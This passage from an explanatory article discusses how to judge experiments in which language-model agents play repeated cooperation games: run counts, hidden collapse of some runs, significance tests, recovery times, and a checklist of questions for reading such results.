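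Small experiments can miss such a split. If a quarter of runs collapse, there is a 42% chance (0.75³) that none of three runs will. The published result would then be an average near 99% with a tiny standard deviation, which would look very reliable. With 23 runs, the chance of seeing no collapse is about 0.1%.

Besides plotting each run separately, the experimenter should define collapse in advance, for instance as cooperation below 20% over the last 20 rounds, and report how many runs met the definition. Ye and colleagues use the Mann–Whitney test, which ranks the runs and doesn't assume their results follow a bell curve. No test makes up for too few runs, however. With three runs per condition, the smallest two-sided p-value this test can produce is 0.10, even if every run in one condition scores higher than every run in the other.

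Recovery times need similar care because some agents never recover before the game ends. Averaging only the agents that did would make recovery look fast even in a condition where few agents recover. Reporting the share of runs that recovered by round 40, along with the median recovery time where at least half did, avoids this.

### A checklist for other people's results

| Question | Failure it would expose |
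|---|---|
| How many independent runs does each condition have, and does the interval use them? | Thousands of linked rounds pass for a large sample |
| Does the paper show every run? | An average of 50% describes runs that ended near 0% or 100% |
| Is the ± figure a standard deviation, a standard error or an interval? | The result looks more or less certain than it is |
| Did the agents ever face a defection? | A model counts as forgiving when it had nothing to forgive |
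| Is there a matching partner that never defects? | Unprovoked defection counts as retaliation |
| What else changed along with memory? | New instructions, a new layout or old reasoning caused the effect |
| Does the result survive a second layout and a second model? | One model's sensitivity to formatting passes for a general effect of memory |
| Could the agents answer questions about their own history? | A failure to read the log passes for a social attitude |
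| Did the study test more than two history lengths? | A sharp drop at one length passes for a steady decline, or goes unnoticed |
| How does the paper count agents that never recovered? | The least forgiving condition appears to recover fastest |
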